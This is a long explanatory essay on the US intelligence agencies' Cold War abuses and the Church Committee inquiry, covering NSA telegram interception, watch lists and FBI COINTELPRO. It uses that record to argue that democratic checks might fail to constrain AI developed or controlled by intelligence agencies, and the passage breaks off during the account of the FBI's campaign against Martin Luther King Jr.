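# The record of US intelligence agencies under oversight, and what it implies for AI run by intelligence agencies

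## What is the warning, and whom were the agencies meant to answer to?

The US intelligence community is the group of federal agencies that collect and analyze information about foreign governments, groups and people, and about certain threats at home. Since 1945, some of these agencies have repeatedly run secret programs, against Americans as well as foreigners, that Congress, the courts or the public either did not know about or knew about and did not stop. That record is a warning about secret power in a democracy. The warning now also applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, which companies and governments are trying to build. If an intelligence agency built or controlled such a system, people outside the agency might be unable to hold it in check.

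### The agencies and the checks on them

The record mostly concerns three agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which Congress created in 1947, gathers intelligence abroad and carries out covert operations for the president. The 1947 law denied it police powers and any internal security function, so a CIA program aimed at Americans at home was hard to reconcile with its charter. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts communications and breaks codes. The FBI is mainly a police force, but it also hunts spies and terrorists inside the country. Since 2005 a Director of National Intelligence, a post that Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, has coordinated all the intelligence agencies and advised the president.

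There are five kinds of check on the intelligence agencies. The president can order, forbid or stop what they do. Congress writes the laws they work under and approves their budgets, and each chamber has had a permanent intelligence committee since the 1970s. Courts can rule a practice unlawful when someone brings a case, and since 1978 the FISA court has ruled in secret on government requests for surveillance. Inside the executive branch, inspectors general investigate misconduct and general counsels advise on what the law allows.

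The press and whistleblowers are the fifth check. Unlike the others, they have no authority to examine anything. From here on, "overseer" means a person or body that does have that authority. The press and whistleblowers have often found things out before the overseers did. Seymour Hersh's December 1974 story in the New York Times, on CIA spying against the antiwar movement, set off the Senate inquiry on which most later accounts rely. Forty years later, Welna (2015) remarked in *Latest Domestic Surveillance Issues Conjure Up Church Committee's Probe* that much of the recent news about secret surveillance had come from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and not from Congress.

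### The Church Committee

On January 27, 1975, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to create a select committee on intelligence, soon known as the Church Committee after its chairman, Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat. The resolution, reprinted in the committee's *Rules of Procedure* (1975), directed it to find out how far federal agencies had engaged in "illegal, improper, or unethical" activities. Its specific questions included whether the CIA had run an illegal domestic operation, what the FBI and other agencies had done against citizens, how well the executive branch supervised the agencies, and whether the law needed changing. The committee had eleven members, six from the majority party and five from the minority. It could subpoena witnesses and documents and, in principle, had direct access to any relevant document in the executive branch.

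The Church Committee gave its staff as 100, including 60 professionals, in *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), the first book of its final report. The U.S. Senate Historical Office puts the peak at 150 in *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. In about fifteen months, the senators and staff interviewed some 800 witnesses, held more than 250 closed hearings and worked through over 110,000 pages of documents.

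The committee reported that it had obtained every type of document it wanted except President Nixon's files, which a court order kept from it. But despite its Senate mandate and subpoenas, it could never search an agency's files itself; each agency chose which documents to hand over. The agencies also refused it information in some important areas, including their arrangements with informers and foreign services. The committee was also lucky. One of its investigators recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he and a colleague had made no progress with the NSA for weeks until May 1975, when the Rockefeller Commission, a separate White House inquiry, gave the committee a copy of the CIA's "family jewels", a compilation of roughly 800 pages in which CIA employees had described past abuses. Two references to the NSA were buried in it.

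The committee published 14 reports. Its final report, published in April 1976, fills six books and 2,702 pages, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021), and contains 96 recommendations. Before publication, the committee cut three chapters (on cover, espionage and budgetary oversight) at the agencies' request. But it released its report on assassination plots over the executive branch's objections.

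The committee examined a limited number of programs in depth, chosen because they illustrated general problems. That method can establish that abuses happened under every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's, but not how common they were. The committee thought that the agencies had in general gathered and evaluated intelligence with distinction, and it never doubted that the country needed them.

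### Church's warning

Church gave his best-known warning, about the NSA's power to intercept messages, on the television program *Meet the Press* on August 17, 1975, while the inquiry was still running. "That capability at any time could be turned around on the American people," he said, as quoted in The Village Voice's *No Place to Hide*. He warned that no telephone call or telegram would then be private, and that the government could overhear even careful attempts to organize resistance. The Levin Center quotes him calling the result an "abyss from which there is no return".

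Church's argument is relevant to AI for two reasons. First, it concerns what an agency could do, so it holds even if everyone at the NSA in 1975 was honest. Second, it describes a harm that would be hard to reverse, because surveillance on that scale would disable the opposition that might otherwise end it. This is why Church wanted law and supervision in place beforehand. A senator's remark on television is weak evidence that any of this was about to happen. The committee's finding that the NSA had already obtained millions of private telegrams is stronger evidence that the agency's capability could be used against Americans.

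Church declared for the presidency in March 1976, and critics dismissed the inquiry as a vehicle for his campaign. Gary Hart, a Democratic member of the committee, told the CIA's chief historian that early signs of grandstanding had dismayed him so much that he complained to the majority leader (Robarge, *Interview with Former US Senator Gary Hart*). This is a reason to discount some of the rhetoric, but much less of a reason to discount the findings, which came from the agencies' own papers and which Republican members largely shared. John Tower, the Republican vice chairman, acknowledged "intelligence excesses" in a separate statement, though he worried that Congress would restrict the president unnecessarily.

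### Escape and acquiescence

A secret program can get past an overseer in two ways. In an **escape**, an agency acts without the knowledge of an overseer who has a right to know, or misleads that overseer. In **acquiescence**, the overseer knows, or could easily find out, and does not act.

Suppose a Senate committee asks an agency for a list of every database it keeps on Americans. If the director leaves one off the list, the agency has escaped the committee. The committee has acquiesced if it receives the full list but the chairman locks it in a safe unread.

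Oversight of the CIA has failed both because the agency withheld information and because an overseer declined to hear it. In 1975 Church asked James Angleton, until recently the CIA's head of counterintelligence, whether the agency had been obliged to tell the president about a domestic surveillance program. Welna recounts that Angleton agreed it had, "without any question", and did not dispute that nobody had told the president. Two years earlier, the CIA's director had offered to brief John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, on a major operation. According to the short history *Church Committee Created*, Stennis told him to go ahead with the operation and added, "I don't want to know."

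The terms apply to one overseer at a time. When a president orders a program and the agency hides it from Congress, the agency has escaped Congress but hardly the president, who did worse than acquiesce. So a single program may need two or three verdicts. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the second book of the Church Committee's final report, describes a "clear and sustained failure" by the officials responsible for controlling the agencies, and an equal failure by the agencies to keep those officials informed.

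The distinction matters mostly for choosing remedies. A legal duty to report, or an inspector with access to an agency's files, makes it harder for the agency to escape oversight, but does little when a committee chairman would rather not know what the agency is doing.

### The warning as an argument

The warning applies to *intelligence-run AI efforts*, meaning those that develop or control frontier AI (the most capable models of their time) inside an intelligence agency, under its direction or in close connection with it.

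1. Secrecy weakened the checks on US intelligence agencies.
2. The agencies, or the officials above them, used the room this left them.
3. Advanced AI would raise the stakes.
4. So democratic checks might fail to constrain an intelligence-run AI effort.

The case that secrecy weakened the checks on intelligence agencies begins with the Church Committee's findings. For twenty-five years, Congress funded the agencies based on a fragmentary account they gave to a few legislators. Members who did learn secrets had no institutional means of discussing them with colleagues. Courts hear only the cases that people bring, and a woman who does not know that the government is opening her mail will not sue. Judges turned away others under strict rules on standing, which determine who may bring a case. No statute authorized the NSA's intelligence work. Later evidence comes from secret law, meaning classified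 rulings and legal opinions about what the state may do, and from Snowden's 2013 disclosures. But secrecy does not explain every failure of oversight. Stennis could have known and chose not to, and the committee noted occasions when Congress mainly pressed for more intelligence activity, some of it at the expense of citizens' rights.

There is little doubt that the agencies' powers were abused, given the NSA's collection of telegrams, the CIA's and FBI's programs against domestic dissenters and, a decade after the committee reported, the Iran-Contra affair. Who was responsible is still disputed. The Church Committee concluded that agencies often committed excesses under pressure from high officials, but occasionally started improper activities on their own and then concealed them. Others put more of the blame on high officials. In *Unearthing and Reckoning with the Intelligence Excesses of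 the Cold War*, a podcast conversation with the editors of a new edition of the committee's report, Feinberg, Hochman and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that agents went rogue and describe orders from presidents of both parties. Hart also blamed presidential authority, "broadly defined". But he conceded that after many hours of testimony the committee never established who had ordered the plots to kill Fidel Castro, because officials spoke in euphemisms that let a president deny everything. In this case, the most notorious one, the claim that the orders came from above therefore rests partly on inference.

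Whether an agency acted alone or on orders from the White House matters a great deal to anyone designing a safeguard, though it may make no difference to the citizen affected. Tighter presidential control is a sensible remedy for an agency that acts alone, but it makes an obedient agency more dangerous under a lawless president.

The claim that AI would raise the stakes is a forecast, and history can support it only by analogy. The Church Committee made a similar point in 1976, when it said that the technology that let the United States verify arms treaties also let its user listen to private conversations. One limit on the agencies then was a shortage of readers. The committee found that they collected far more raw material than their analysts could digest. Software that reads, sorts and summarizes at scale would loosen that limit. The size of the effect depends on what current systems can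 do and how far the agencies have adopted them. The same software might also help an overseer search an agency's records.

Even if all of this is granted, the conclusion follows only if today's checks resemble those in place before 1975. Since then Congress has created the intelligence committees and the FISA court, and someone who thinks these reforms worked can accept the whole history and still reject the warning. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, was unwilling to assume that they had worked. She told Welna in 2015 that without another investigation as rigorous as Church's, nobody could be sure that abuse had stopped. That is fair, but this uncertainty supports the pessimist no more than the optimist. The evidence that could settle the matter is how the reforms performed under strain, especially after 2001.

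The conclusion is also modest. It is qualified with "might" and leaves open whether a private company, the armed forces or a civilian department would be any easier to constrain.

### Three arrangements

"Intelligence-run" can describe three different situations, and the warning does not apply to them equally.

*An agency builds the system.* It would hire the researchers, own the computers and hold the finished model, all of it classified. Congress would pay for the work through a secret budget, and few people outside the agency would know what to ask. This arrangement is the closest match to the Cold War programs, so the historical record bears on it most directly.

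*An agency controls access.* A private company builds the model, and the agency decides who may use it or which version the public gets. Company staff, investors and customers would still see part of what went on, and any of them might talk or sue. That is a limited safeguard, because private cable companies secretly cooperated in giving the NSA the telegrams.

*An intelligence official directs national policy.* The official sets the rules for those who have AI systems, or advises the president on those rules, but need not have a system of his or her own. In October 2026, as Gizmodo reported, President Trump named the Director of National Intelligence to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Much policy of this kind has to be published in orders and rules for companies to follow it, so a wholly secret program is less of a worry than when an agency builds the system. The greater worry is that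 the official can base a decision on classified information that nobody outside can check, and that the agencies he or she supervises may benefit from the decision.

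## How did the NSA come to read Americans' telegrams?

During the Second World War, military censors had access to every telegram that entered or left the United States, and they passed copies of foreign messages to military intelligence. The Army's codebreakers wanted to keep this access after the war, so they made an arrangement in August 1945, code-named SHAMROCK. The NSA took it over when President Truman created the agency in 1952, and the arrangement lasted until 1975. The fullest account is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976), a staff report in the third book of the Church Committee's final report.

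The 1945 arrangement had a precedent in the Black Chamber, a secret government bureau that broke foreign codes in New York from 1919 to 1929. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency* cites a 1931 letter in which the bureau's former head, Herbert Yardley, told his publisher that the presidents of two telegraph companies had agreed to supply it with cablegrams. The 1945 arrangement took in everybody's telegrams, whereas Yardley said the companies had given the Black Chamber only messages in code.

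### The bargain with the companies

On August 18, 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, the Army sent two men to New York to persuade the companies that carried most of the country's international telegrams to let it intercept them. An official at ITT refused. A vice president of Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the Attorney General ruled the interception illegal. The Army's men then went back to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president agreed the same day, provided that the Attorney General found the program lawful. RCA's president also said he would wait to hear from the Attorney General.

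The companies' lawyers had all advised them to stay out. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a telegram to divulge its contents, with a few exceptions. The Army's and Navy's own lawyers thought the plan was legal, but the executives doubted that a civil court would agree. They also feared that the communications union, which had often reported minor breaches of the rules, would report this more serious one.

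It is unclear whether Attorney General Tom Clark gave the companies the promise they wanted in 1945. In its summary, the committee inferred that he "apparently" did, because the copying began soon afterwards. In its detailed account, which draws on Army papers that surfaced just before publication, it reported that none of those papers shows him doing so. ITT and Western Union had started by September 1 and RCA by October 9. In March 1946 the Army still conceded in a letter that the operation's legality "has not been established", which suggests that the companies went ahead without the ruling they had asked for.

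There is better evidence for the later assurances. On December 16, 1947, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal, saying he spoke for the president, told ITT and RCA that their help was essential to the national interest and that they would not be prosecuted. He warned them that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to have the law changed. The chairmen of the Senate and House Judiciary Committees heard about the government's position with the companies, and the Senate committee approved an amendment to section 605 in closed session. Because the vote was not unanimous, the committee let its chairman decide whether to send the bill to the full Senate. The Defense Department's representative told him that the department did not want the matter discussed there, and the bill went no further. In 1949 the companies got new assurances from Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson.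 The Church Committee found no evidence that they ever asked again.

The failed amendment weakens the argument that the government simply believed SHAMROCK was lawful. Section 605 let a company disclose a message "on demand of other lawful authority", but the Committee on Government Operations pointed out that the companies never relied on those words and instead tried to have the law rewritten. The episode also shows that a few members of Congress knew something about the arrangement in 1948 and let it continue.

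After 1949 the program needed almost no one's consent. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, testified that to the best of his knowledge no president after Truman had known of it. At each company only a few people knew, mostly mid-level executives, and they assumed the arrangement had been valid when their predecessors made it.

### From paper tape to a search by name

The companies handed over telegrams in different ways. RCA did not want its employees to do the sorting, so it gave the Army's men office space and the paper tapes of all its international messages. Sidney Sparks, a former RCA executive, told the House subcommittee that if RCA had picked out only the foreign lines, "everybody and his brother" would have guessed the purpose. ITT agreed to let the Army microfilm everything. Western Union's own staff ran the camera and copied only certain foreign messages,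 and a courier collected the film at about four in the morning.

The arrangement was kept so quiet that companies lost track of it. In February 1968 a vice president of Western Union International, which had taken over Western Union's overseas business, found the microfilm machine in his company's transmission room. When the company asked the courier about it, he said he came from the Department of Defense and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The NSA kept receiving copies until 1972, when company officials rediscovered the practice and stopped it.

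RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape in the 1960s. Couriers took the reels from New York to the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and returned them the same day. To spare them the trip, the CIA posed as a television tape company in 1966 and rented an office in lower Manhattan where the NSA could copy the tapes. The CIA withdrew in 1973 because its general counsel disliked the agency taking part in any operation inside the United States.

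In the 1950s the volume of paper had probably made it impossible to select messages by their content. By 1964 the new tapes let the NSA sort RCA's traffic electronically against a list of words, which could include an American's name. The companies, which had worried about the law in 1945, never asked what the NSA was extracting, and the NSA never told them. The agency estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in SHAMROCK's last two or three years. There is no figure for the whole thirty years.

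### The watch list

Other agencies gave the NSA the names of Americans to look for. In the early 1960s the NSA watched for messages about a few Americans who had dealings with Cuba, and about possible threats to the president. It began using Americans' names systematically after October 20, 1967, when General William Yarborough, the Army's intelligence chief, cabled the NSA's director. Yarborough asked for any sign that foreign governments were controlling or influencing American "peace" groups and "Black Power" organizations. A senior NSA official later called the request "unprecedented".

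The director agreed the next day and notified the United States Intelligence Board, the interagency body that set the NSA's tasks. The board never discussed or approved the inclusion of Americans. NSA officials later argued that the board's members had approved the practice by sending in names. That argument is weak because the agencies sending in names wanted the information, so they were not a check on the request.

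On July 1, 1969, the NSA gave the watch list a charter and a code name, MINARET. The charter covered Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances", whether or not a foreign government was involved. Under the charter, an "equally important aspect" of the project was to restrict knowledge that the NSA was collecting such information. Reports that mentioned Americans now went out marked Top Secret and "For Background Use Only", with no serial number or sign that they came from the NSA. The agency asked some recipients to destroy the material or return it within two weeks, a request it did not make even for its most sensitive legitimate intelligence.

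The NSA said that these precautions protected its sources and the privacy of Americans. These reasonable concerns do not explain why the agency hid this material more carefully than other secrets obtained in the same way. The committee concluded that the difference was that this material involved Americans. Benson Buffham, the NSA's deputy director in 1975, testified that he believed intercepting messages between Americans fell outside the agency's mission.

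Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 American names appeared on the list. The FBI submitted about 950 of them, the Secret Service about 180, the CIA about 30 and the Defense Intelligence Agency 20. The NSA added 50 to 75 itself, typically the officers of a listed organization. The list peaked in early 1973, with 600 American names and 6,000 foreign ones.

The number of resulting reports is less certain. The committee puts it at about 2,000, but dates them to 1967–73 in one place and 1969–73 in another. The later starting date is more plausible, since a footnote explains that the NSA had destroyed its material from before the fall of 1969. If the count does start in 1969, the full total was higher by an unknown amount. However, a statement the NSA drafted for its director, Lew Allen, in October 1975, included in the White House's *Presidential Handwriting, 10/28/1975* (1975), puts the total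 for the whole period at about 1,700.

The number of reports understates the intrusion. To find messages about a listed organization, analysts might have to read all its members' messages, and a search for one person could turn up messages from anyone who mentioned him. The NSA intercepted a message that mentioned a senator's wife, others about a peace concert, and an article that a magazine reporter in Southeast Asia was sending to his editors in New York. It even picked up invitations a supporter of the Vietnam War had sent to speakers for a rally.

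The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control of domestic dissidents, which was what Yarborough had asked about. Raymond Wannall, a senior FBI official, testified that the names his bureau supplied had yielded very little of value. Allen said publicly that the NSA's work had helped prevent a major terrorist act in the United States and stop some large drug shipments. Yet according to his draft statement, the restrictions on handling the material had reduced its value so much that the effort was probably not worthwhile.

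The committee concluded that at least two attorneys general and two defense secretaries were generally aware that the NSA was monitoring Americans, and that none of them stopped it. In January 1971 Noel Gayler, then the NSA's director, wrote to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Attorney General John Mitchell about the NSA's contribution to "domestic intelligence". He mentioned drug trafficking and foreign support for subversion, but not watch lists. Laird, Mitchell and Mitchell's successor, Richard Kleindienst, all said they did not recall the watch list. Gayler, who became director in August 1969, testified that he learned of it about ten months later. A senior subordinate contradicted him, saying that Gayler had known everything in the MINARET charter and endorsed it.

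### The telephone booths

The drug watch list is the clearest case of one agency using another to get around the law. In 1970 the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, a federal police agency, believed dealers were arranging shipments by calling a South American city from public telephones in New York. The bureau decided it could not legally tap the phones. That April its director asked the NSA for any intercepted communications about drug trafficking, and in September the NSA began to monitor telephone circuits between New York and the city.

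The government had avoided a legal limit on tapping a few phone booths by carrying out a far wider search. The circuits it monitored carried calls from all over the country, because the telephone system routed most calls to South America through New York. The NSA eventually monitored 19 such links.

The bureau also gave the NSA the names of 450 Americans, 250 of whom were on the active list at its height. The NSA sent the bureau and the CIA about 1,900 reports on drug traffickers. In the program's defense, the East Coast station sent headquarters fewer than 10 percent of the calls it intercepted, and headquarters passed on fewer than 10 percent of those, so less than one call in a hundred ended up in a report. But operators had to review many personal and business calls before discarding them.

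In October 1972 the NSA asked the CIA to take on part of the monitoring. Young servicemen on short tours staffed the East Coast station, and the NSA did not want to trust them with Americans' names, so it gave the names to the CIA's career operators. Three months later the CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, advised that the monitoring might violate section 605, and that it served law enforcement, which was outside the CIA's charter. The CIA withdrew, but the NSA, which had no charter, continued until June 1973.

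Soon afterwards it destroyed all its records of the drug program, including internal memoranda, although it ordinarily kept material for five years or more. A senior official said there hadn't seemed to be "any point in keeping them". The loss mattered because outside inquiries could reach wrong conclusions even when documents survived. The Rockefeller Commission reported in 1975 that the CIA had instructed its staff not to gather information on Americans in this program. The Church Committee then examined a CIA memorandum from November 1972 which showed that the NSA had supplied the "sensitive" American names for that purpose.

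### A prosecution exposes the list

Justice Department lawyers discovered the watch list by accident. In 1973 the government was prosecuting several members of a group that the FBI and the Secret Service had put on the list two years earlier. Courts had begun to require prosecutors to disclose electronic surveillance of defendants, so Henry Petersen, the assistant attorney general in charge, asked the intelligence agencies what surveillance they had. On August 28 NSA officials told him that they had intercepted the defendants' communications and that they opposed any disclosure.

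Petersen wrote to Attorney General Elliot Richardson that the department had "no previous knowledge" of the program. But according to NSA officials, two of Richardson's predecessors had seen Gayler's memorandum. If the officials are right, those attorneys general never told the lawyers whose cases the program might affect. The government dropped the prosecution rather than describe the watch list in court, so no judge ever ruled on whether the watch list was legal.

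The Supreme Court's Keith decision of June 1972 made the list hard to defend. It required the government to get a warrant for electronic surveillance of domestic organizations, even for national security, but left open what the president could do about foreign powers and their agents. When Petersen asked how the FBI reconciled its requests with this ruling, the bureau's director, Clarence Kelley, answered that the NSA had not really conducted surveillance of the defendants, because it did not know whose messages it might pick up. But the FBI itself had given the NSA names to look for, and more than 600 of them were still on the list.

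On October 1, 1973, Richardson told the NSA that the list was legally questionable and that it must stop sending the results to the FBI and the Secret Service. He said the agency could still pass on relevant information it acquired while routinely pursuing foreign intelligence. Allen, who had become director in August and had already suspended distribution, promised to send nothing more until the legal questions were settled. But he maintained that the NSA had collected Americans' messages only as "an incidental and unintended act", and that its practice therefore already met Richardson's terms. The NSA formally closed the watch list that fall.

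### The legal theory

The NSA's general counsel, Roy Banner, told the committee that no statute controlled, limited or defined the agency's interception of communications. Congress had indeed never given the NSA a charter, and the agency's powers came from secret executive directives. But the lack of a charter did not exempt the telegraph companies from section 605.

The NSA's practices also appeared to conflict with its own directives. From 1958, the directive governing its work excluded "unencrypted written communications", which on a plain reading includes ordinary telegrams. The NSA replied that the phrase referred to mail. This is possible, since the CIA was already opening mail and the drafters may have wanted to keep the NSA out of it. Another directive excluded messages between private Americans, but roughly a tenth of the watch-list reports came from such messages.

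Banner's second claim was that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not restrict the NSA when its purpose was "solely to obtain foreign intelligence". The courts had not settled the question, though a federal appeals court gave the agencies some support on a related point in 1974. It held in *Butenko* that section 605 did not make wiretaps unlawful if the government conducted them solely for foreign intelligence. But even if Banner was right about the law, his theory did not cover what the NSA had done, because the agency's purpose had not been solely foreign intelligence. MINARET's charter extended to Americans with no foreign connection, and the drug list served a police agency. The Committee on Government Operations made the same objection to SHAMROCK, some of whose contents the NSA had used for internal security.

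Allen's claim that the collection was "incidental" is half true. The committee accepted that, apart from the South American telephone circuits, the NSA was already monitoring the channels in question for foreign intelligence, so an American's telegram could well have reached its tapes by accident. But the NSA then deliberately searched the tapes for that American by name and sent what it found to the agency that had supplied the name.

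Messages that the NSA really did pick up by accident could also have lasting effects. Until 1974 the agency kept files on about 75,000 Americans, many of whom had probably only been mentioned in an intercepted message. The committee accepted that the NSA had compiled the files for its foreign intelligence work. But according to the Committee on Government Operations, CIA employees could use them without restriction for at least 13 years.

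### The fight over the hearings

SHAMROCK outlasted the watch list by more than a year and a half. According to the Church Committee, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended it on May 15, 1975, though a White House memorandum gives the month as March. The NSA said the program was no longer a valuable source and the risk of exposure had grown. In May 1975, the committee also received the "family jewels", which mentioned an office in New York for copying telegrams.

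L. Britt Snider, the committee lawyer who wrote *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, spent the summer trying to find out what the office was for. The NSA did not answer his first inquiry. In July it replied to his written questions that it could brief only Church and Tower, but that briefing never took place. After the New York Times reported in August that the NSA was eavesdropping on private cables, the agency wanted to give its side and sent an official to brief Snider. The official said that in practice nobody looked at Americans' telegrams. But Tordella, who talked to Snider at his home one Sunday in September, acknowledged that the NSA had used Americans' names to select messages in a few cases, and that it would have sorted the SHAMROCK tapes in the same way.

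The administration tried to keep all this out of public hearings. On October 7 Attorney General Edward Levi asked Church, on President Ford's behalf, to postpone the committee's hearings on the NSA, and Church agreed. But a House subcommittee under Bella Abzug, a New York Democrat, had gone directly to the telegraph companies. On October 23 Levi came to her hearing room moments before the hearing was due to start and asked her not to proceed. He could not say which national security interests were at risk, and she went ahead. Within hours the Church Committee voted to hold public hearings after all.

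Four days later, the White House papers show, Ford followed his advisers' recommendation and let Allen testify about the watch list but not about SHAMROCK. The memorandum he read gave protecting the companies as the main reason for secrecy. It also acknowledged that the committee had raised serious questions of illegality, and cited Ford's public position that the government would not use classification to hide wrongdoing. According to the memorandum, Ford himself was one of five Americans still on a watch list, for his own protection.

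Church wanted to publish a report on SHAMROCK anyway. Ford telephoned him and other members to object, and Levi came in person to argue that publishing it, and especially naming the companies, would harm national security. Snider had some sympathy with this argument, because he thought the companies had acted out of patriotism and that exposing them would make others reluctant to help. The committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, answered that the companies owed their customers privacy. The senators voted, largely along party lines, to publish, and on November 6 Church read the report into the record, including the companies' names. Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had overridden a president's objection and published information the president considered classified.

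Levi also testified that day about the law on NSA surveillance. He admitted that he did not know the agency's current procedures for handling Americans' messages. Church suggested that he therefore did not have "the foggiest idea" whether those procedures were legal, and Levi replied that he supposed he had a vague idea.

Abzug's investigation continued into 1976. Ford tried to extend executive privilege, a president's claim to withhold information from Congress, to the telegraph companies' records. The attempt failed, and Western Union International gave Abzug's subcommittee an eight-year-old list of the NSA's targets.

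In March 1976, as the Church Committee's final report was about to go to press, the Defense Department announced that the NSA had "discovered" a file on SHAMROCK in the hands of a junior employee. More papers turned up in the National Archives in April. They moved the program's known start from 1947 back to 1945 and revealed the attempt to change the law. Snider found the timing highly suspicious but could not pursue it because the committee was about to close.

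### Why nobody was prosecuted

No official or company faced criminal charges. When administration officials asked Abzug to cancel her hearing in October 1975, one reason they gave was an ongoing Justice Department criminal investigation. Calhoun (1977), in *Prosecutive Summary*, outlined for senior department officials the results of a task force's inquiry into electronic surveillance connected with the CIA. According to MuckRock's *The Justice Department refused to prosecute CIA for illegal surveillance*, the department had decided in 1976 not to prosecute anyone for the CIA's illegal surveillance and mail opening, and it decided the same in 1977. One of its reasons was that prosecutions would not prevent such surveillance from recurring. MuckRock calls the department's reasoning highly flawed, and this reason is odd, since deterrence is one of the usual purposes of prosecution.

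A case over the NSA's programs would have faced further obstacles. The companies could have pointed to promises from two defense secretaries. NSA officials could have said that attorneys general had known and raised no objection, and that no court had ruled against them. The agency had destroyed its drug records and its early watch-list material. A trial would also have brought the NSA's methods into open court, and the government had already dropped one prosecution to avoid that.

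People who believed that SHAMROCK had violated their rights sued the companies. The NSA later accepted part of the criticism. In NSA's *The Time Of Investigations, Part 2 of 2*, an article for agency staff, an NSA historian wrote that the investigations had exposed inappropriate activities, "some of them probably illegal".

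## How did the CIA and FBI act against domestic political opponents?

The NSA intercepted Americans' messages and gave the results to other agencies. The FBI, which supplied most of the American names on the NSA's watch list, also tried to harm the people it was watching. This was disruption, which means secretly interfering in people's lives, whereas surveillance means collecting information about them, for instance by tapping their phones or paying informants to attend their meetings. Targets of disruption may lose a job or a marriage without suspecting that the government was involved.

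From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran five formal programs of disruption against Americans, which it called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". The CIA's domestic programs in those years were mostly surveillance, even though Congress had denied the agency any internal security function in 1947.

Surveillance made it possible for the FBI to disrupt its targets. According to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report based on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, the bureau was already investigating all five groups of targets intensively, so agents could find the targets' weaknesses in its files.

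### Five programs

In August 1956 the FBI began the first program, against the Communist Party. The FBI had evidence that the party had taken part in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s, which gave it some reason to use methods meant for foreign agents. FBI witnesses also said that the Supreme Court had made it impossible to prosecute party members under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the government's overthrow. The committee noted that those rulings came in 1957, after the program had started, and suggested that the witnesses might have been thinking of an earlier case.

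Over the next twelve years the FBI's targets had less and less to do with espionage. In 1960 it told field offices to step up their efforts against communist infiltration of other organizations, from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People to a local scout troop. Agents usually told a leader of the organization about the alleged communist in its ranks. In 1961 the FBI added the Socialist Workers Party, a Trotskyist group with no known part in spying. The FBI later conceded that the party had never engaged in organized violence. In the letter that opened the program, the FBI complained, among other things, that the party ran candidates for public office.

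The program against the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, which began in 1964, best fitted the FBI's stated aim of preventing violence. Agents mostly targeted the organizations named at the start and used the most harmful techniques comparatively rarely. In August 1967, after a summer of riots, the FBI started another program against what it called "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups". Its first list of targets included the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King Jr.'s nonviolent civil rights organization. George Moore, who headed the section responsible, told the committee that he could not satisfactorily explain why the Conference was on the list.

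The last program, in 1968, targeted the "New Left", which the program's supervisor could define only as "more or less an attitude". Its targets included a student who had carried an obscene sign at a protest against censorship of a campus newspaper, and another who had written to the paper to defend the protest.

### How headquarters approved an action

Senior officials at FBI headquarters decided which COINTELPRO actions agents could take. A field office sent headquarters a written proposal, and a supervisor there made a recommendation. Approval normally had to come from the assistant director in charge of the Domestic Intelligence Division or someone more senior, and many proposals went up to J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director. Headquarters approved 2,370 of the 3,247 actions that field offices proposed, or 73 percent. More than half of the approved actions targeted the Communist Party.

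Every ninety days or so, the field offices had to report any tangible results. Headquarters told them to credit the program when they were unsure what had caused an event, and it often rewarded agents who reported successes. Even so, the offices claimed results for only 527 actions, or 22 percent.

These controls served efficiency and secrecy. The official in charge of FBI inspections testified that he checked whether agents were pursuing the program effectively, not whether it was proper. Headquarters judged each proposal mainly by its risk of "embarrassment to the Bureau", which included public criticism and revealing the FBI's interest to the target. When the committee asked Moore whether anyone had discussed the program's legality, he answered, "No, we never gave it a thought."

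Many of the actions were petty. In 1968 the FBI's Chicago office filled out 217 forms offering beds to antiwar demonstrators, all with false names and addresses, and sent people on long journeys to houses that did not exist. When an underground newspaper advertised for a pilot to drop flowers on the Pentagon, an FBI office answered the advertisement. The publisher went to the airport with 200 pounds of flowers, but no pilot came.

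Other FBI actions did lasting damage. Agents sent anonymous letters accusing people of infidelity to their spouses, and tried to get people fired. The supervisor of the New Left program said that before recommending such a letter, he would ask how a couple's separation would help disrupt the movement. About 18 percent of the approved actions directly targeted speaking, teaching, writing or meeting. In one, the FBI wrote anonymously to a university about two instructors who were helping to pay for a student newspaper, and the university's president put both on probation.

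Some actions could have got people killed. FBI agents falsely labeled members of violent groups as police informers. Moore said that, as far as he knew, nobody had died because of this technique in the cases his section handled. Asked whether that was luck or planning, he replied, "Oh, it just happened that way, I am sure." The FBI also sent the leader of a Chicago street gang an anonymous letter claiming that the Black Panthers had "a hit out for" him. The Church Committee found that the FBI hoped he would retaliate. Field offices listed at least four assaults among their "results".

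### The campaign against Martin Luther King Jr.

The FBI's case against King began with the suspicion that communists were influencing the civil rights movement. In a memorandum of August 26, 1963, the FBI's Domestic Intelligence Division called communist attempts to influence the movement an "obvious failure". Two days later King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech at the March on Washington. On August 30 the division called the speech "demagogic" and King the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". Hoover later told Congress publicly that communist influence on the movement was "vitally important", although, according to the Church Committee, the facts had not changed significantly.

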